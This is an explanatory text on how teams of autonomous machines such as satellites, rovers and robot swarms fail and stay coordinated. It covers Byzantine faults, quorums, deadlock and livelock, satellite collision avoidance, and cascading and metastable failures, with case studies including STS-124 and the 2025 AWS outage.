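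If one agent in a team of four is faulty, the other three can still agree on a plan. A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them passes what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has.

- *D is faulty.* A sends "switch" to all three. B has "switch" from A, "switch" from C and whatever D sends. The majority is "switch". The same holds for C.
- *A is faulty.* A sends "switch" to B, "stay" to C and "switch" to D. All three pass on what they received, so all three end up with two votes for "switch" and one for "stay". They all switch.

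In the second case the order may have been a bad one, but the working agents follow it together.

In general, a team needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones. Suppose some set of rules let six agents tolerate two faulty ones. Three computers could then each simulate two of the six agents. One faulty computer would corrupt at most two simulated agents, which the rules can tolerate. The three computers could therefore tolerate one faulty member, which is impossible. The same argument works for any team of 3f agents divided into three groups of f.

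The number of messages rises steeply with the number of agents and faults. For a single order, the scheme above takes 9 messages with four agents and one fault, while the corresponding scheme for seven agents and two faults takes 156. Lamport and colleagues show that agreeing on a time to within ten minutes is as hard as agreeing exactly, so allowing some slack in the time of a manoeuvre doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. A dead link between two agents looks the same as a fault in one of them, so the scheme may not be able to handle four satellites if one is faulty and a link between two of the others is dead.

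Signed messages make the problem solvable for any number of agents and any number of faulty ones, provided no faulty agent can forge another's signature. B and C can show each other the signed orders they received. If A signed two different orders, both detect it and fall back on the same default. Simple signatures are enough if the only danger is random malfunction, because a damaged computer is very unlikely to produce another's signature by accident. Protection against a deliberate attacker requires proper cryptography.

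### A cracked diode on the launch pad

On 13 May 2008, a simple defect caused a Byzantine fault in the Space Shuttle *Discovery* while it was on the pad for mission STS-124. Its four main computers began to disagree, even though they ran the same software and received data from the same interface unit over a shared cable. The rules called for removing any computer whose data did not match the others'.

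Bergin (2008), in *STS-124*, reported the sequence of events within days. Computer 4 received different data from the other computers, and they voted it out, as programmed. Three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2. Engineers powered both down and queried the interface unit they suspected, and computer 3 then fell out of step with computer 1. No two of the four computers now agreed. Engineers replaced the interface unit, although nobody yet knew why it had failed.

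*Murphy Was an Optimist*, a presentation by the Honeywell engineer Driscoll, traces the whole event to a crack in one diode in the interface unit. None of the computers was faulty. The crack ran across the path of the current, so the diode acted as a capacitor and the first bits of each message came out too weak. These bad messages went out 25 times a second, and a computer could read the weak bits only if its receiver was sensitive enough. Receiver sensitivity varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 failed first, probably because it had the least sensitive receiver, and the others followed as the crack widened.

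Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault as one that presents different symptoms to different observers. This definition is more useful to engineers than one about lying, because it covers a part that does the same thing every time but sends a signal at the edge of what receivers can read. A shared cable doesn't prevent this kind of fault, because one receiver can read a signal halfway between 0 and 1 as a 0 while another reads it as a 1.

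Four computers were enough to survive this fault. According to NASA's account, the error was in the rules for handling it, which were not designed for Byzantine faults. The computers needed to compare what each had received and agree on one version before acting, as B, C and D do in the example above. Instead, they treated disagreement as a sign that other computers were faulty. Driscoll considers any mechanism that votes out members inherently dangerous, because a single fault can cause it to remove healthy ones. He prefers units built as pairs, in which the two halves check each other and shut down if they differ.

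The Shuttle had a similar failure more than 25 years earlier, when a laboratory technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable and the reflected signals split the four computers into two disagreeing pairs. Airliners are vulnerable too. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) describes an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight control computers all shut down as it landed in Taipei in June 2020. The plane stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. Daniels attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem and argues that the published solution would have prevented it.

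### Teams that split

A *partition* divides a team into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Some partitions are deliberate. In Starling's extended mission, a crosslink radio stayed off until a spike in the density of the electrically charged gas around Earth triggered it to switch on (NASA, 2025).

The standard defence against two groups adopting different plans is a *quorum*, a minimum number of agents that must agree before a decision counts. In a team of five, the quorum is normally three, so if the team splits into three and two, only the group of three can make new decisions. This works because any two groups of three share at least one member, and that member will not approve two conflicting plans.

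If a team of four splits into two pairs, neither pair can decide anything with a quorum of three, but with a quorum of two both can, and they may adopt different plans. Adding a fourth member to a team of three also doesn't help it tolerate more crashes. A team of three with a quorum of two can still make decisions after losing one member, but not two, and the same is true of a team of four with a quorum of three.

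One remedy is to give A two votes, for a total of five, and require three for a decision. In an even split, the half with A can then decide. The team can also still decide if it loses A, since B, C and D have three votes between them, but not if it loses A and one other machine.

Byzantine faults require larger quorums, because if two groups share only one member, that member might be faulty and send each group a different message. In a team of 3f + 1 with at most f faulty members, a quorum of 2f + 1 is enough, because any two quorums share at least f + 1 members, and at least one of these must be working properly. For a team of four with one possibly faulty member, the quorum is three.

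A quorum rule determines which agents may decide, but not what the rest should do until they reconnect. A server that can't reach a majority can refuse requests until the network recovers, but two satellites cut off from the other three in a group of five keep moving and have to follow some plan. Designers can give every plan an expiry time and a fallback that is safe whatever the others do, such as staying on the current orbit without manoeuvring. The majority can then plan around the fallback without hearing from the pair.

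### When members never come back

When a team cannot replace lost agents, each loss brings it closer to having too few for a quorum. If a team of five keeps a quorum of three, it can never make another joint decision after the third loss, although two agents still work. The team can instead shrink its membership after each loss and base the quorum on the agents that remain. The table compares the two approaches for a team of five that loses its members one at a time.

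| Losses | Still working | Fixed quorum of three | Shrinking membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Can decide | Can decide with 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Can decide if all three are in contact | Can decide with 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 | Blocked for ever | Can decide if both are in contact |
| 4 | 1 | Blocked for ever | Blocked, as one agent cannot form a quorum of two |

Each change of membership is a joint decision, so it needs a quorum of the old team. This works if there is time to vote between losses. If a common cause kills three of the five at once, the two survivors cannot approve a smaller team and are as stuck as they would be with a fixed quorum. In theory, losses before a vote are also easier to handle than losses during it. Fischer and colleagues show that agreement is possible even with arbitrary delays if a majority of members are working at the start and none fail during the process.

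Shrinking the team is also risky, because a silent member may still be working. Suppose D and E are out of contact, and A, B and C vote to continue as a team of three. C then reboots from an old copy of its memory that lists all five members. If C next loses contact with A and B but can hear D and E, these three have a quorum of the original team, while A and B have a quorum of the new one. Each group can now adopt its own plan while following the rule that was supposed to prevent this. The list of members therefore has to survive a reboot, like the important data that Candea and colleagues kept in a separate store.

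A faulty member can also get healthy ones expelled. TTP/C, a data network designed for cars and also used in aerospace, keeps a shared list of which units are working. In a research project, engineers irradiated one of its control chips with heavy ions. According to NASA's account, the damaged chip sometimes sent messages slightly too early or too late. Units with fast clocks accepted the early messages and units with slow clocks rejected them, which split the network into two groups. The rules required the smaller group to shut down. When the faulty chip was in the larger group, or rejoined after a restart, it kept dividing the remaining units, and in several tests the whole system eventually failed. Later versions of the chip have better protection against such errors.

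Permanent losses also weaken a team's protection against agents that send conflicting messages. Four agents can tolerate one such agent when messages are unsigned. After one permanent loss, the remaining three can tolerate none, even though their quorum still works for ordinary crashes.

Expulsion has a further limit when the machines move, because D stays in orbit after the others remove it from the list. If D is still working and has the old plan, it may carry out a manoeuvre that the others have cancelled, or return to a position that they have given to another machine. The remaining members have to keep clear of D until they can confirm that it has stopped or accepted the new plan, which they may never be able to do.

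## Why do working agents block or dodge one another?

Agents that agree on a plan can still fail to carry it out, because several of them may need the same place at the same time. Rules that are sensible for each agent can then stop the whole group. In a *deadlock*, agents wait for each other and none can move. In a *livelock*, agents keep reacting to each other but make no progress. Both can happen without a broken part or a lost message.

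### Four rovers at a crossing

Suppose four rovers on the Moon reach the crossing of two narrow tracks at the same moment, one from each side. They drive on the right. The crossing is made up of four squares, each big enough for one rover, and a rover going straight across uses two of them. The northbound rover, for example, needs the south-east square and then the north-east one, which is the first square the westbound rover needs. In the same way, every rover's second square is the first square of the rover coming from its right. If all four drive onto their first squares together, each finds its second square occupied, and all four wait.

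In 1971 the computer scientists Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. They were writing about programs that compete for a computer's resources, but the conditions fit the rovers well:

1. **Mutual exclusion.** Only one rover fits on a square.
2. **Hold and wait.** A rover keeps its first square while it waits for its second.
3. **No pre-emption.** Nobody can take a square from the rover that is on it.
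4. **Circular wait.** Each rover waits for a square that the next one holds, all the way round.

Designers can prevent deadlock by making sure one of these conditions never holds. On the ground, people often break the third condition by stopping one of the programs and restarting it later. A rover could do something similar by backing out of the crossing, unless another rover has pulled up behind it.

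Each rover could break the second condition by reserving both of its squares before it enters either one. But if a rover fails after making a reservation, the others have to decide when to cancel the reservation, and they can't tell whether the rover has failed or only stopped transmitting.

Designers can break the fourth condition by numbering the squares 1 to 4 in the order in which traffic circulates and requiring every rover to reserve its squares in rising order. Three of the rovers already do this. The fourth crosses square 4 and then square 1, so it has to reserve square 1 before it enters square 4. A circle of waiting rovers is then impossible, because each rover would have to hold a lower-numbered square than the one it is waiting for, and the numbers cannot keep rising all the way round a circle. This works without a leader or a vote, but no numbering can stop a rover that breaks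 down on square 1 from blocking the others.

### Safe and stuck

Robots on open ground have no squares to reserve, so many use a *control barrier function*, a formula for the remaining safety margin. For two robots a distance d apart that must stay at least D apart, the margin can be h = d² − D². Each robot heads for its goal. If its motion would shrink the margin faster than αh per second, where α is a constant, the controller makes the smallest change to the motion that respects this limit.

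Suppose two such robots meet head-on, with D = 1 metre and α = 1. They can approach each other at up to 75 centimetres per second when 2 metres apart, about 10 at 1.1 metres, and 1 at 1.01 metres. Braking is always a smaller change to their motion than swerving, so they slow down until they have practically stopped, a metre apart and facing each other. This prevents a collision, but the robots may never reach their destinations.

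Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) analysed such standstills mathematically in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*. They found that in a deadlock, the pull towards each robot's goal exactly cancels the push from the safety limit. They proved that these deadlocked positions always exist and lie on the boundary of the safe region. A follow-up, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), identifies controller settings, starting points and goals that always lead to deadlock. During a deadlock the controller still keeps the robots safe, as it was designed to, but the controller in the head-on example was not designed to ensure liveness.

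Two robots in open space may get past each other by luck. If they are slightly out of line, a small sideways pull draws each one past the other, and it grows as they move. A wall or a third robot can block their way.

Grover and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that each robot runs for itself, and they prove that the robots reach their goals without colliding. They simulated it with two and three robots and tried it on small wheeled laboratory robots called Khepera IV. They probably used so few because the complexity of their analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. Two robots that block each other can simply circle clockwise around the point midway between them until they have changed sides. Because they face each other, the same rule sends them in opposite directions.

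Robots can also act before they get stuck. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), robots check at every time step how symmetric their situation is. If a deadlock seems to be coming, they change speed slightly and keep their heading.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) try to prevent deadlock altogether in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*. They use a table of numbers to set how much each robot gives way to each of the others, and derive conditions on that table that rule out deadlocked states. They also enlarge the safety margin in advance, because real robots have limited braking. In simulations, the method coped with failed robots. This matters for teams that cannot be repaired or reset, because rules for escaping deadlock often assume that the robot in the way can cooperate.

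### Two agents that keep dodging

Suppose two rovers meet head-on in the north lane of a two-lane track, and both follow the rule "if the lane ahead is blocked, change to the other one". They both move to the south lane, find it blocked and move back. Because they apply the same rule at the same moment to mirror-image situations, they will keep making the same choice. This is a livelock, which *Integrated Task and Motion Planning for Multiple Robots* (2016) describes as a situation in which robots can still move but make no progress towards their goals.

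On a grid, a planner can detect that a robot is going round in circles by checking whether it has been in the same state before. *db-LaCAM* (2025) points out that this check can fail for a wheeled robot, which may return to the same spot facing a different way and so be in a new state. The planner in that paper instead tracks each robot's estimated remaining cost to its goal. If the estimate alternately rises and falls, the planner treats the robot as livelocked and offers it a more varied set of motions, so that one of the robots is more likely to step aside.

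The rovers can also toss coins. In each round, each rover changes lanes with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. The round succeeds if exactly one of them changes lanes, which happens half the time. They always need one round and have to start again half the time, so the expected number of rounds E satisfies E = 1 + E/2, which gives E = 2. The chance that ten rounds all fail is 1 in 1,024.

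When more machines decide at random whether to go first, each should go with a lower probability. If exactly one of four rovers should enter a crossing first and each flips a fair coin to decide whether to go, exactly one goes only a quarter of the time. If each instead goes with probability one quarter, the success rate rises to 27/64, or about 42%.

The tosses must also be independent. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. If identical rovers start from the same value, they get the same tosses and make the same dodges until they fall out of step. Designers can prevent this by including each rover's serial number in the starting value.

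Fixed priority is faster. If the rover with the higher serial number always yields, one round is enough, and the rovers need no messages as long as each has the other's number. But if the rover that should yield has lost its steering or has not detected the other, the one with priority drives straight at it. Priority can also leave an agent waiting for ever. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (2020) describes an intersection where many robots cross in one direction and a single robot needs to cross the other way. Always favouring the larger group moves the most traffic, but the single robot may never get through. Designers can avoid this by raising an agent's priority the longer it waits.

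Coin tosses are reasonable when a failed round delays the agents by only a few seconds. They are unsafe when the agents would collide if both went at once, or when a deadline allows only a few rounds, since three rounds in a row will fail one time in eight. Fixed priority suits conflicts that must be settled on the first attempt, as long as there is a backup in case an agent that should yield doesn't.

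### Who moves in orbit?

When two rovers each wait for the other to move, they lose time. Satellites cannot stop, so two on a collision course will collide if each waits for the other to change course.

SpaceX has by far the most experience with this problem, through its Starlink satellite network. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total, 207,152, is one every 76 seconds. If pairs of satellites tried to settle that many encounters by tossing coins, about 200 would still be unresolved after ten rounds.

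Starlink's satellites move when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, or when they meet additional criteria based on distance. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. The 207,152 manoeuvres are therefore not a count of narrowly avoided collisions. If each had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have led to about 0.06 collisions on average. The real figure is presumably higher, because the threshold is a minimum.

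For the same reason, the growth in manoeuvres is hard to interpret. SpaceX reported 144,404 for the six months to May 2025, but de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that it had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring. The count for the following six months was 148,696.

In practice, SpaceX's Starlink satellites nearly always give way. Outside special agreements, other operators moved their satellites to avoid them fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA publishes its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and sticks to them.

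When another operator's satellites climb or descend through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually arranges to split responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. The passing satellite is responsible while the encounter is still far off, and Starlink takes over as the encounter gets closer. This is fixed priority with a backup, because Starlink can still move if the other satellite fails to.

### When both sides move

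The arrangement with NASA works because one side keeps to its published plan. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, explain why it fails between two highly automated fleets. A Starlink satellite rechecks its path about every ten minutes. It stops changing its routine manoeuvres 12 hours ahead, but can still change course to avoid a collision. In 2023, when the paper was written, the US Space Force compared everyone's published paths only once every eight hours. If both fleets decide this late, neither can get the other's new plan in time, so both satellites may dodge into each other's path. Making one fleet responsible for dodging doesn't fully solve this, because the other may be making a routine orbit correction at the same time.

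Hejduk and colleagues say that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is only partial, because Cosmos 2251 had been defunct for years and could not manoeuvre. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) blame the collision mainly on poor sharing of manoeuvre plans, which can be a problem even when only one satellite can manoeuvre.

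An unannounced manoeuvre can also create a danger. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without its operator sharing the plan, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a description of the company's own tracking system, the Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the system detecting the change. SpaceX has an interest in promoting the system, but a check that runs every eight hours might not have caught the change before the encounter.

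Sometimes the two sides don't agree that there is a conflict. China told the United Nations that it had moved its space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites, and the United States replied that none had come close enough to endanger it. Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggests that China may have a lower threshold for moving, or that the two countries measure or calculate differently. A rule about who yields doesn't help much if only one side thinks it applies. Something similar happened in 2019, when a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid an increased collision risk and an ESA satellite had to move instead.

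One dodge can in principle lead to another. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) describes how one fleet's manoeuvre could make another fleet's forecast wrong and prompt a second manoeuvre, creating new close approaches. Oktenli presents this cascade as a risk but says it is not inevitable. For satellites, it would be a kind of livelock that uses up fuel with each round.

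### The Starling–Starlink trial

NASA's four Starling satellites planned their own manoeuvres and flew close enough to one layer of Starlink satellites that the two fleets needed to coordinate. NASA, SpaceX and several partners used the situation to develop a way for two automated fleets to decide which one moves.

Hejduk and colleagues initially favoured a central database that would accept a satellite's new flight path only if it didn't conflict with those already there. Whoever submitted a conflicting path would have to change it. The researchers later realised that this rule penalises operators who update their paths often, since each update can reveal a conflict they must then fix. Operators could exploit this rule by updating rarely. Paths that were free of conflict when submitted can also become dangerous later, because solar activity changes the drag on satellites.

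They also considered letting the central service assign each manoeuvre to one side. It would have needed details about every satellite that operators might not want to disclose, and operators from different countries would have had to obey it. They settled on a shared list of close approaches, where each approach has one of three labels:

- *None* means that neither operator has taken a position yet.
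- *Claimed* means that one operator will move. It submits a new path, and the other should keep to its existing one.
- *Refused* means that an operator will not move, for example because its satellite has no working thrusters or because it heard about the approach too late.

The design called for the service to check a new path in under a minute, but operators could still try to outwait each other. An operator that can decide 12 hours ahead can outwait one that needs to commit 24 hours ahead. If both refuse to move, or both wait too long, neither moves.

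In the trial, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre autonomously, according to NASA. This shows that the whole sequence can work when both systems use a service that SpaceX built. But NASA describes only one close approach and gives no success rate, so the result is poor evidence of how often the scheme would fail in heavy traffic. It is also little evidence of how the scheme would handle a spacecraft that won't give way, since Starling accepted responsibility for moving.

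The service runs on the ground. Two teams on the far side of the Moon could use the same three labels over a crosslink, but each would have its own copy of the list, and a lost message could make the copies differ.

### If the dodging stopped

Thiele and colleagues estimate how soon a collision would follow if every satellite in low Earth orbit stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation. Their estimate, called the CRASH Clock, fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025, and the latest version of their paper gives 2.5 days for 4 May 2026. The estimated chance of a collision within the first 24 hours rose from under 1% in 2018 to 17% in 2025 and 33% in 2026.

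The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. In the busiest layer, around 550 kilometres up and 30 kilometres thick, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The density is about 2 satellites per 10 million cubic kilometres, which makes about 3,600 satellites in the layer.
2. Two satellites count as colliding if their centres pass within 10 metres, so each satellite has a target area of about 300 square metres.
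3. They typically pass each other at 10 kilometres per second. In a day, each satellite therefore sweeps out about 260 cubic kilometres.
4. Multiplying that volume by the density and by the number of satellites, and halving the result because each collision involves two of them, gives about 0.09 collisions a day, or one in 11 days.

Adding up all the layers and all types of tracked object gives 5.5 days.

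The second step matters most. A pass at 10 metres is a possible collision, not a certain one. Thiele and colleagues chose 10 metres because satellites can be 30 metres long and would be tumbling. With 4.8 metres instead, and a correspondingly smaller distance for debris, the 2025 estimate rises from 5.5 days to 23 days, and the 2018 estimate rises to 701 days. The estimate fell about thirtyfold from 2018 to 2025 with either set of distances, so the trend is much more reliable than any single value.

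The method also ignores that operators space their satellites to avoid conflicts. To check this, Thiele and colleagues simulated the actual orbits and counted passes within 1 kilometre and within 100 metres. The results agreed with the gas calculation to within a factor of two. But they ran the 2025 simulation from a single starting point, without atmospheric drag, and a pass within 100 metres is still far from a collision. Leaving out debris too small to track, by contrast, makes the estimate too optimistic.

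The estimate has changed once since the paper's first version, which gave 2.8 days for June 2025 and 121 days for 2018. According to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, the paper was revised in response to feedback from the community.

Operators are unlikely to all lose control at once, though a severe solar storm comes closest to causing this. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to counter the extra drag. The drag and mass manoeuvring together made collisions very difficult to forecast. In such conditions, errors in predicted positions can reach several kilometres, so working satellites would be dodging based on forecasts too imprecise to show which way is safe.

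A small team far from Earth has more freedom to choose its orbits. In a formation like Starling's later one, a drifting satellite passes its neighbours at a distance. Satellites that wait for each other in such a formation lose observing time, as rovers would, but they have time to try again.

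## How does one fault bring down the whole team?

A team can fail because a fault that starts in one place ends up affecting every member. In contrast, rovers stuck at a crossing and satellites that keep dodging each other may all be in working order. When a fault does spread, the members may all share its cause, or the survivors may fail under the work they take over from failed machines. The team's reaction may prolong the trouble after the fault is gone. A partly broken machine may also hold back the healthy ones.

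### One cause, four failures

Suppose each of the four satellites around the Moon has a 10% chance of failing during the mission. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each satellite's failure probability comes from a cause that would disable the whole team, such as an error in their shared software. The probability of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of losing all four is about 1 in 100, although each satellite is as reliable as before. Doubling the team to eight would cut the chance of losing every satellite to 1 in 100 million if they failed independently, but with the shared cause it would stay at about 1 in 100.

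In the *beta factor model* used by risk analysts, beta is the share of each component's failures that comes from a common cause. The model is a simplification because it assumes that either one component fails by itself or the whole group fails together. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes it as useful when data are scarce. The NRC's own models use records of past failures to estimate how often a shared cause disables two, three or more components. Satellite formations have hardly any such records, so any value of beta for them is largely a guess.

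The effect of a common cause of failure depends on how many team members the task needs. The table shows the chance that too few satellites survive, with each satellite's chance of failure fixed at 10%.

| Satellites needed, out of four | All failures independent | A tenth from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 34% | 32% |

The meteoroid watch needs two of its four satellites, so the common cause more than triples its risk of failure. If a task needs three, the risk hardly changes, because two separate failures are already the greater danger. If it needs all four, a common cause slightly lowers the risk, because the same number of failures ruins fewer missions when they happen together.

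Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides, separates the *root cause*, which explains why one item failed, from the *coupling factor*, which explains why several did. He equates looking for coupling factors with looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures or environment. A fleet of identical spacecraft has nearly all of these:

- **The same code.** An error like the one in ROMEO's orbit software is in every satellite that runs the program.
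- **The same trained model.** If four rovers use one neural network to judge the ground, and it mistakes a certain kind of shadow for flat soil, all four will drive into the same kind of hole. Voting does not help, because four copies of the network will tend to agree on the wrong answer.
- **The same radiation storm.** A burst of particles from the Sun can reach every craft in a formation, and identical chips have identical weak points.

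The failures need not happen at the same time. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room. The damp makes every detector more likely to fail, but they may fail at widely separated times. Radiation damage that builds up over months could likewise disable four satellites weeks apart, and the first two losses would seem unrelated.

Designers can reduce the risk by making the members different, but different machines may still share a part. In 1998, packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, according to the NRC. The different drives gave no protection against this fault because both kinds of pump contained packing. Similarly, two orbit programs written by separate teams could use the same faulty table of constants.

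### Work passed on to the survivors

Rausand defines a *cascading failure* as one in which an item fails and shifts its load to others, which then fail and shift their load in turn. This can happen even if the machines in a team have no weakness in common, as long as they take over each other's work.

Suppose the four satellites also relay data for rovers on the surface and divide this work equally. Relaying drains the battery, and a satellite that relays too much in one orbit enters safe mode and drops out. D then fails permanently, leaving A, which can relay 95 units per orbit, B, which can relay 120, and C, which can relay 140.

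- *If each satellite was relaying 71 units*, the total is 284, and the three survivors take on about 94.7 each. All of them cope, though A only just.
- *If each was relaying 72 units*, the total is 288, and the survivors take on 96 each. That is too much for A, which drops out. B and C are left with 144 each, which is too much for both.

The tipping point is 71.25 units per satellite, where each survivor's share reaches A's limit of 95. Below that load the team loses one satellite, and above it all four. A, B and C could together have relayed 355 units, more than the 288 required, but the team failed because it divided the work equally. If A had taken 95 units and the other two 96.5 each, all three would have survived, but they would have needed to know each other's limits to divide the work this way.

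For identical satellites, the tipping point depends only on the size of the team. Four can absorb one loss if each runs at no more than 75% of its limit, and ten can do so at up to 90%, so a larger team is more robust here. However, a team that cannot recover lost members uses up this margin. If four satellites run at 60%, the remaining three run at 80% after the first loss, and the remaining two would have to run at 120% after the second.

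Extra load can also cause failures gradually. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, compare this to a four-engined aircraft flying on three engines, where each failure makes the next more likely. They think this may describe robots that sort or move objects, but it fits less well where a lost robot leaves no work for the others to take on. Failures can also spread through something other than extra work. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another.

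### Overload that outlives its cause

A team can also stay overloaded after it has recovered everything it lost. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave this pattern its name. In a *metastable failure*, an overload keeps itself going after the event that started it has passed. It develops in four steps:

1. **A vulnerable state.** The system copes with its normal load but has too little spare capacity to recover from every temporary overload.
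2. **A trigger.** For a while the load rises or the capacity falls.
3. **Feedback.** The overload creates extra work, for example because agents repeat requests that nobody has answered.
4. **A persistent bad state.** The trigger disappears, but the extra work is now enough to keep the system overloaded, and it gets very little useful work done.

Suppose the satellites' crosslink network can carry 100 messages a minute, in order of arrival, and the satellites send 60 new ones. If a message gets no reply within a minute, the sender transmits it again, up to three times in all. Then a fault interrupts the network for five minutes. Messages and repeats pile up, and by the time the network returns, the queue holds more than seven minutes of traffic. Every new message now waits more than a minute for a reply, so its sender transmits it three times, which raises the load to 180 messages a minute.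 The queue keeps growing and nearly every message arrives late, even though the original fault is over.

Although the network was running at only 60% of capacity, it could not recover by itself once every message was being sent three times. For that, the satellites would have had to send fewer than about 33 new messages a minute. An interruption of a few seconds would have done no lasting harm, because the backlog would have cleared before any reply was late. The network could recover if the satellites sent much less for a while, but an order to do so would have to wait in the same queue. A standing rule that each satellite waits longer after every failed attempt is safer because it needs no order.

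Operators often run a system in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and deals with 90% of requests, lets the service handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

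Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to see how common the pattern is. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade to such failures. In the cases from public reports, the most common feedback was repeated requests, which sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes or undiscovered bugs. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM lasted over three days.

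These counts show that metastable failures happen and can be severe, but not how often, because companies tend to publish reports only on serious outages. Huang and colleagues also had to use their own judgement where reports were vague. For teams of machines that people cannot reach, the remedies are more worrying than the counts. In over 55% of cases, recovery involved reducing the load directly, for example by dropping requests, and people with access to the system generally decided when to do it.

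Bronson and colleagues describe these failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable, and demonstrates the approach on a simple example.

### How an old plan erased Amazon's addresses

The AWS outage of October 2025 included a metastable failure, but it began with a collision between two copies of the same program. A program called the Planner regularly issued a new plan that listed which machines should answer requests to the database DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. They worked independently in separate locations so that any one of them could carry on alone. According to AWS, this is how they collided:

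1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. In the meantime the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. The second Enactor then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The first Enactor's old plan was now in force, so deleting it removed every address for the database.
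5. Without the deleted plan, no Enactor could apply another, which is why engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

Each step makes sense by itself, and the collision could not have happened with only one Enactor. AWS had added the copies to make the system more resilient. A satellite could make the same mistake if it checked that its plan was the latest, spent most of an hour behind the Moon, and then carried the plan out without checking again.

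The missing addresses triggered a metastable failure in the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. Lease renewals timed out and returned to the queue, and this feedback lasted until engineers reduced the incoming work. The missing addresses were not themselves a metastable failure, because no overload kept them missing.

The backlog also meant that new machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks failed even when the machines were fine. The results alternated between "failed" and "healthy", and the system kept removing machines and putting them back. This overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that took even more capacity out of service. Some applications were left with too few machines to carry the load. Engineers ended this by switching off the automatic response, which let all the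 healthy machines return.

The event lasted fourteen and a half hours. Two of the engineers' main fixes restrained automation that was working as designed. AWS says it will limit how much capacity the health checks can remove. A similar limit would be useful in any team whose machines can remove one another.

### Dead motors and live signals

A member that fails completely is often less harmful than one that half works. Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm of simple robots that stay within radio range of one another, move together towards a beacon and surround it. They considered how six kinds of robot failure would each affect five things the swarm does. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects. All the serious ones involved a robot that could no longer travel but might still be transmitting. The others tried to stay in contact with it, so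 it anchored the whole swarm. A total loss of power was the least harmful failure, because the other robots drove round the dead one.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested a similar swarm of ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots. Each robot steers away from neighbours that come too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turns towards the middle of the group, which it estimates from the other robots' infrared signals. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours, which makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. No robot can tell the beacon's direction by itself, and the method needs at least five robots.

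The researchers made robots fail during the trials and measured how long the others took to leave them behind. Each figure for a failure comes from ten runs.

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failed robot caused no delay | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 seconds |
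| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs |

A dead robot delayed the swarm by about one minute, compared with about nine for a half-broken one. The times varied widely between runs, but the four complete breakdowns in the last row are hard to dismiss. Even when the swarm got away, it sometimes left up to three healthy robots behind with the broken ones.

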